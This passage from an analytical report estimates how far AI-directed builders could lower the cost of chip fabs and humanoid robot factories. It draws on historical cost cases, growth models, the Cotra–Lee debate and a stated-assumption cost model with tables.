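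South Korea is the usual counterexample. It kept building standard designs with the same companies, and its reported costs fell. Critics note that those figures come from the industry and that nobody has audited them independently.

New safety rules explain only part of the rise in American nuclear construction costs. Researchers at MIT found in 2020 that over half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers. They also found that some tasks at recent plants took up to 13 times as long as the industry had estimated. Crews waited for materials or redid work after late design changes. A superhuman manager could probably prevent much of this delay and rework, which makes nuclear construction one of the more promising industries for such a manager, though the regulator's review would remain.

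### What produced the large falls

The table sorts the cases by cause. Falcon 9 appears at its ratio to the corrected NASA estimate, not the original one.

| Case | Change in cost | Requirement dropped | Higher volume | Cheaper location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimills | Down by a quarter to a half | Making iron from ore | No | No |
| Solar equipment | Down 14-fold in 10 years | Some testing and durability | Yes | About a factor of two |
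| Falcon 9 | Less than a quarter of the estimate | Oversight and contingency | No | No |
| Tesla in Shanghai | Down 65% in about two years | Much of the automation | No | Most of the saving |
| US nuclear plants | Up nearly fourfold in 8 years | None, and regulators added more | No | No |

Only the solar industry cut the cost of its plant more than tenfold, and it needed both an enormous market and a move to a cheaper country to do so. Dropping a requirement, as minimills did with the blast furnace, quickly made plant up to a few times cheaper, but each requirement can be dropped only once.

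These causes have rough equivalents in a fab. One is dropping a requirement, such as small transistors. TSMC's Dresden plant, which accepts larger ones, costs about a third as much per wafer as its Arizona plan. Location also matters, since a fab building costs half as much in Taiwan as in the West. The effect of high volume on chip tools is mostly untested, because ASML sells so few scanners. In solar, a fivefold saving remains after excluding the effects of location and better cells. If the same saving applied to all the tools in a $20 billion fab, the fab would cost $8 billion.

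None of these industries has a process as tightly coupled as leading-edge chipmaking. Solar comes closest in its materials and methods, but the finest metal lines on a solar cell are about 22 micrometers wide, some 1,700 times as wide as the lines a standard EUV scanner prints. A bad cell also spoils at most one panel. Rockets are tightly coupled in that one failed strut can destroy them, but engineers can fire an engine on a test stand and see the result within minutes, rather than waiting three months for a wafer. Nuclear plants are coupled through their safety analysis, in which moving one pipe may mean recalculating several systems, and their costs rose. This is only a hint that coupling makes plants hard to make cheaper, because there are so few cases and because regulation and low volume also set nuclear power apart.

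### Famous cases and human builders

People remember Falcon 9 because it succeeded, and have forgotten most of the rocket companies that promised the same and failed. Studying only the successes can make luck look like good method. Suppose 100 teams use equally good methods, and chance typically halves or doubles a project's cost. The luckiest team would be expected to spend between a fifth and a sixth of the normal cost.

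The record looks worse in a less selective sample. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, has collected data on more than 16,000 of them, and only 8.5 percent met both budget and schedule. The average overrun was about 1 percent for solar farms and 120 percent for nuclear plants, though nuclear power is also a famous case, cited as often for failure as SpaceX is for success. These figures compare projects with their own budgets, not with earlier projects, so they measure how optimistic the budgets were more than how costs changed over time. But they are a reason to distrust announced savings like those for Tesla's Nevada cell plant.

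All of these builders were human, so a superintelligent builder could exceed the 14-fold fall in solar. It could look for unnecessary requirements in every industry at once, and might have foreseen in 2017 that a robot would struggle with a fiberglass mat. But it would not automatically have the other things these builders relied on, such as a century of accumulated scrap or customers for hundreds of gigawatts of panels.

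It is harder to judge how much time superhuman engineering would save. Powell and colleagues cite window glass as the model for simplifying a process. Between the 1880s and the 1950s, manufacturers merged separate steps into one, in which molten glass floats on a bath of liquid tin and comes out flat enough to need no grinding or polishing. A better designer might have thought of the tin bath decades earlier. But when the British firm Pilkington built a full-scale line, it ran for 14 months before producing any saleable glass.

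## The first plant and the later ones

A builder that has designed an etcher costing a tenth of today's price still has to make it with existing machines. It will pay today's prices to have the vacuum chamber milled and to buy control chips from a fab. Its first plant will therefore cost roughly as much as anyone else's. Its tenth plant could be much cheaper, because by then the builder can use machines it made itself.

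### From purchased tools to the builder's own

The builder would begin by ordering tools from toolmakers, either standard models or machines made to the builder's own designs. People would do most of the installation at first, because robots are scarce. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the world made only about 16,000 humanoids in 2025.

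The builder next makes better equipment in its own workshops, probably starting with pumps, pipework and wafer-handling robots. Etching and deposition tools could follow, and scanners would come last because their parts are the hardest to make. Each replacement ends a payment to a supplier, and some of the new machines help make the next ones. The purchased tools can keep running until the builder has something better.

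### People directed by AI

Davidson and Hadshar estimate in *The industrial explosion* that AI-directed human labor could raise physical output about tenfold. Workers would carry phones with cameras and microphones, and an AI would advise each of them in real time and coordinate whole projects. They multiply a twofold gain from better individual work, a threefold gain from better-run firms, and another doubling as office workers move into manual jobs, then round the result down from 12 to 10.

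The factor for firms seems too high. It comes from studies in which a firm two standard deviations above the mean is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average firm. Binder's more cautious analysis of similar gaps between plants yielded only about 12 percent more manufacturing output from the same inputs. The factor for extra workers raises total output without making any hour of work more productive, so it does little to lower the cost of a plant. Extra workers also add almost nothing to the output of a machine that already runs day and night.

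The estimate fits construction better. Semiconductor Digest reports that a large fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of construction work. At about $57 an hour, that comes to the $2 billion in wages assumed earlier for a $20 billion fab. If AI direction made each hour six times as productive (2 × 3), the owner would save about $1.7 billion, or 8 percent of the fab's price.

### Machine prices during a rush

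Other investors would see the same opportunity. Binder expects them to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so the prices of physical goods would rise at first. Idle factories would start up again, and more people might work in factories for a while.

A standard approximation gives the size of the price rise:

price rise ≈ d / (a + b)

Here *d* is the percentage by which buyers would increase their orders at the old price. For each 1 percent rise in price, suppliers make *a* percent more and buyers order *b* percent less. If *d* is 30, *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 1, the price rises by about 20 percent. If suppliers can't make any more that year, *a* is zero and the price rises by 30 percent.

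Chip tools went through a milder version of this in 2026. By late July, the five largest toolmakers were taking one and a half to two times as long as before to deliver their main machines, according to *半导体设备交期翻倍，一石激起千层浪* (俊熹, 2026). The shortage is mainly of high-precision parts, whose makers need two to three years to expand and doubt that the demand will last. *Chip equipment makers face waits of up to 40 months* (Wang, 2026) describes how this shortage has spread through the toolmakers' supply chain. TSMC raised its investment budget for the year to between $60 billion and $64 billion, partly because tools had become more expensive. According to *Samsung, SK Hynix race to secure chipmaking tools* (Chen, 2026), those two companies responded to the shortage by considering earlier orders. Ordering earlier lengthens the queue for everyone else.

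ASML's management indicated in July that it had room to raise prices, and *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the company planned to do so despite TSMC's resistance. ASML's gross margin reached 57.5 percent in the third quarter (Nordqvist, 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*), compared with 52.8 percent for 2025. Its quarterly profit was €5 billion, up from €2.1 billion a year earlier (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*). Higher volume and a better mix of products explain part of the improvement. Some customers want to place orders as far ahead as 2030 (Shilov, 2026, *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*).

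Queues for equipment delay the first plant more than the later ones. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* points out that a power transformer takes about three months to make, but buyers wait years for one. Binder's growth calculation therefore counts the three months and ignores the queue. That is reasonable for a builder that makes its own transformers, but the builder still has to wait in the queue for its first plant's transformers.

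### From today's economy to a fast-growing one

A simple version of Binder's transition model shows how much a small start matters. Suppose a group of investors sets up a fully automated sector that reinvests everything it makes, and the rest of the economy adds a fixed amount each year:

dK/dt = gK + sY

K is the automated sector's capital, g is the maximum growth rate, Y is the economy's present yearly output and s is the share of that output the investors divert. The automated sector produces as much as the whole of today's economy after

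t = (1/g) × ln(1 + gk/s)

years, where k is the capital needed per dollar of yearly output. If investors divert 13 percent of US output, about what now goes into physical capital, this takes about five years. If they divert only 0.1 percent, it takes about twelve. Cutting the investment 130-fold adds only seven years, because s is inside a logarithm. A newcomer with little money is therefore late more than it is excluded, provided that its small sector can really make everything it needs. A sector too small to contain a fab would have to keep buying chips.

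The full model divides the economy into 71 industries and finds the fastest growth path that keeps people's consumption at today's level. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the United States makes little of either compared with what rapid growth requires. Electricity is the slowest of the important industries to grow, since it is already large and its plants need a lot of capital. Binder finds that electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two, while robot production would go from near zero to tens of millions within a few years.

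Construction delays account for much of the first four years. If every plant ran around the clock and new ones opened the moment investors paid for them, electricity would double in 2.4 years. With a half-year delay and half of all output reinvested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. Tearing down surplus buildings for their materials saves a few months at most, because people still live in most buildings and a house contains little that a factory needs.

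The model assumes that capable robots and AI can do every job from the first day. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) instead has automation start at its historical pace and spread from there, with slow-improving tasks holding back the rest. In the paper's preliminary baseline, AI makes output only 4 percent higher by 2040 and 19 percent higher by 2060. Most of the gap between the two forecasts comes from how soon machines can do the last few tasks, and little of it comes from the cost of factories.

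### How fast factories have multiplied

Denain and Rivière instead approach the first years using records of how quickly people have built factories and raised production. They assume ordinary human managers, engineers and workers throughout, so a superintelligent builder should do at least as well if people cooperate with it.

A new robot factory would take 6 to 9 months to build in China if money were not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing car plant in the United States takes 6 to 10 months, so a Western builder who needs a factory quickly would do better to buy an old plant. The table shows how much faster production grew after surges in demand.

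| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, World War II | 1.25 times | 2.8 times |
| US tanks, World War II | 2.57 times | 4.47 times |
| Soviet tanks, World War II | 1.32 times | 1.91 times |
| US synthetic rubber, World War II | about 1 | 4.65 times |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 times | 1.32 times |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1 | 1.7 times |

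In the cases judged most comparable, the surge multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. For mature products such as robot arms, a similar surge would double production every 10 to 16 months. New industries can be slow to start. Even with wartime urgency and government money, building a rubber industry from almost nothing took four years.

Floor space and staff would not be hard to find. Making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory, 40,000 construction workers and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run the lines. The scarce part is the precision reducer, a gearbox that turns a motor's fast spin into the slow, strong motion of a joint. Current world output would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if all of it went to them. But reducer makers can expand much faster than ASML's suppliers, because reducers need tolerances of micrometers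 rather than nanometers and don't require a cleanroom. Denain and Rivière consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible, if a surge in demand began at the end of 2027.

### Cotra and Lee on self-sufficient AI

Ajeya Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee debated in Asterisk how long the builder would depend on people. Cotra thinks that within ten years, AI systems will more likely than not be able to run and expand their whole industrial base without people. Lee gives that less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 to 20 percent.

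Six years before the debate, Lee saw sidewalk delivery robots that seemed to work well and expected them to be everywhere soon, but they spread slowly. He thinks humanoid robots need better hands and must be more durable. A robot whose elbow motor fails after a week is useless in a factory, however good its software. Cotra thinks software limits today's robots more than their bodies do, so better AI would make existing designs useful.

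They also disagree about tacit knowledge, workers' unwritten know-how. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and the textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings a particular machine needs and what goes wrong without them. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could rediscover it by reading, experimenting and doing the job badly at first.

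Like the Samsung engineer, Lee doubts that fabs would gain much from further automation. But he suspects that the difficulty of moving Taiwanese expertise to America may be the bottleneck for new fabs. If so, Cotra's first reply is stronger, because an AI that had learned this expertise could take it to every new site.

Lee's thought experiment doesn't apply to a builder that can hire people. Its first fab will have the toolmakers' technicians and experienced process engineers, and an AI that watches them work can record the settings and the reasons for them. Tacit knowledge is a much bigger obstacle for an AI that nobody will work for. It also gives incumbents less of an advantage if the builder switches to new machines, because nobody has decades of experience with those.

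Lee and Cotra both expect a middle stage, in which people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them what to do. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before full automation. He thinks it would take tens of millions of people, because somebody would have to be at each mine and each telephone pole for the 1 percent of the job that a robot can't do. Cotra finds it plausible that robots could do nearly all the work and that only thousands of people would be needed. Lee's larger number looks safer for the first plants, because those plants buy from suppliers all over the world.

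### An estimate with its assumptions stated

Arguments like this are hard to settle because few people make numerical estimates for a particular machine or plant. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that writers have thought carefully about how capable AI might become but hardly at all about how difficult specific technologies are. It suggests choosing a technology, stating what the AI can do, and estimating the time or resources the AI would need. Binder's solar power system is the only public example it identifies.

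Epoch AI responds to the objection that nobody can model a superintelligence by using a weaker AI as a lower bound. If a billion AIs as good as top human experts could build something within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. Epoch AI also cites Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who worked out in 1903 that liquid-fueled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. It admits that it picked successful examples.

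Here is a rough estimate of that kind for a $20 billion fab and a factory that makes 300,000 humanoid robots a year. The factory's starting price is the $7.6 billion cost of Hyundai's car plant in Georgia, because Denain and Rivière find that robot and car factories make about the same number of products per square foot. The three cases are cheap labor with today's designs, redesign with known methods, and processes that nobody has invented yet.

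In all three cases the builder buys the first plant's machines during a rush and acts as its own contractor, with AI-directed people doing the construction. For later plants it takes over the work of the toolmakers, the contractors and their direct suppliers, and uses robots. It then pays

average cost = D/(pn) + m × (Wk/n + c)

per plant, where n is the number of later plants. D is the cost of one attempt to develop a full set of machines, including prototypes and test runs, and p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, so the builder needs 1/p attempts on average. W is the cost of the smallest sensible toolworks and k is how many toolworks the builder needs. The repeat cost c is everything else that each plant requires with today's designs, and m is the fraction of W and c that remains after redesign.

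| Assumption | Fab | Robot factory |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' share of today's price | $15 billion | $4.6 billion |
| Extra price of machines in a rush | 20% | 20% |
| Work per hour of AI-directed people | 6 times today's | 6 times today's |
| Cost of robot labor | 8% of today's wages | 8% of today's wages |
| Cost of one attempt (D) | $20 billion | $1 billion |
| Chance of success (p): today's designs, known methods, new processes | 2/3, 1/2, 1/5 | 2/3, 1/2, 1/5 |
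| Smallest toolworks (W) | $20 billion, equips 20 fabs | $2 billion, equips 5 factories |
| Repeat cost with today's designs (c) | $5.9 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Fraction left (m): known methods, new processes | 0.7, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.2 |

The fab's repeat cost is calculated from the earlier breakdown of its price. Toolmakers, contractors and their direct suppliers pay $9.1 billion in wages, which robots reduce to $0.7 billion. The builder still buys $4.2 billion of goods from firms further up the supply chain, and the estimate allows $1 billion for taxes and rents. The robot factory's figure uses the same method and assumes that its machine makers divide their income in the same proportions as the fab's second-tier suppliers. An attempt to develop a full set of chip tools costs about as much as ASML and Applied Materials together spend on research in two years.

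To avoid counting savings twice, m covers only materials, bought parts and equipment, since a design that takes fewer hours to assemble saves almost nothing once robots have replaced the workers. The 0.5 for known methods in the robot factory follows Binder's finding that four changes would roughly halve industry's capital cost, starting from an industry where robots had replaced the workers. The fab gets 0.7 because fewer of those changes apply to it. The 0.2 for new processes already includes the savings from known methods. Supplier profit is subtracted only once, when the builder starts making its own machines.

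The results, in billions of dollars per plant, are as follows.

| | First plant | One later plant | Average of 20 later plants | Average of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fab, cheap labor only | 20.8 | 56 | 8.4 | 7.1 |
| Fab, known methods | 20.1 | 58 | 6.8 | 5.0 |
| Fab, new processes | 20.1 | 105 | 6.4 | 1.9 |
| Robot factory, cheap labor only | 7.2 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Robot factory, known methods | 6.5 | 4.3 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
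| Robot factory, new processes | 6.5 | 5.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The first fab costs about $20 billion in every case, because the higher price of the tools cancels the savings on construction. A builder that wants only one more fab should buy that one too, since making its own tools would cost at least $56 billion. With today's designs, making the tools pays off if the builder wants at least four later fabs. New processes beat known methods only if it wants about 18 or more later fabs.

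A robot factory is much easier for a newcomer to build. Its machines are easier to develop and its toolworks can be small, so making the machines in-house pays off with the next factory. It can also start at a fraction of full size, as the American company Agility has done with a 70,000-square-foot humanoid plant. But the $7.6 billion for a full-size factory doesn't cover the parts makers. At 300,000 robots a year, the factory would use 60 percent of the world's current output of two kinds of reducer, so the builder would soon need a reducer factory as well.

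The next table shows the range of average costs for fabs built with new processes when one assumption at a time becomes twice or half as favorable.

| Assumption changed | 20 later fabs ($6.4 billion) | 200 later fabs ($1.9 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an attempt, or chance of success | $3.9–11.4 billion | $1.6–2.4 billion |
| Number of fabs | $3.9–11.6 billion | $1.6–2.4 billion |
| Fraction left after redesign | $5.7–7.8 billion | $1.2–3.3 billion |
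| Cost of robot labor | $6.3–6.5 billion | $1.8–2.0 billion |

The cost of robot labor hardly matters in either column. For 20 fabs, the average cost depends mostly on the cost of research and how many fabs share it. For 200, it depends mostly on the cost of repeating the new process, which is the number with the least evidence.

Once the builder has a working process and its own toolworks, one more fab costs about $1.2 billion, or $1.4 billion with its share of the toolworks. By then, it has spent $20 billion on the first fab and, on average, $100 billion on attempts. The best way to reduce that earlier spending is to learn more before building anything. If good simulation cut the cost of an attempt tenfold, the average cost per fab over 20 fabs would fall from $6.4 billion to $1.9 billion, the same as the average over 200 fabs without it.

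The formula leaves out interest and waiting time. If each attempt takes two years, five in a row take ten. A builder could run all five at once and finish in two years, but it would have to commit the whole $100 billion at the start. If the attempts are independent, it would also face about a one-in-three chance that all five fail.
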